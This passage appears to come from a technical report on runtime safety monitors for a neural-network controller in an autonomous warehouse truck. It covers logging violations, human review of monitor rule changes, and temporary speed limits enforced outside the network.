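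The records should be detailed enough to act on. FAME's monitor logs the broken rule, the margin, and the signals around the event. For the truck, the record should also include the network and monitor versions, so that analysts can separate the effect of a software release from that of a new rack layout.

Yang and Wang would eventually like monitors to learn from harmless violations and adjust their own rules to reduce false alarms. On the truck, this would raise the same problem as a safe region that grows in service, so engineers would have to review each adjustment before release.

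When a record shows that the safety analysis no longer holds, the trucks need a temporary restriction while the team repeats the analysis. The operator can return to the previous network if a new one caused the problem, but this may not help if the warehouse has changed. Limiting the trucks to 3 m/s would reduce the switching distance from 4.85 to 1.55 metres, provided that something other than the network enforces the limit.
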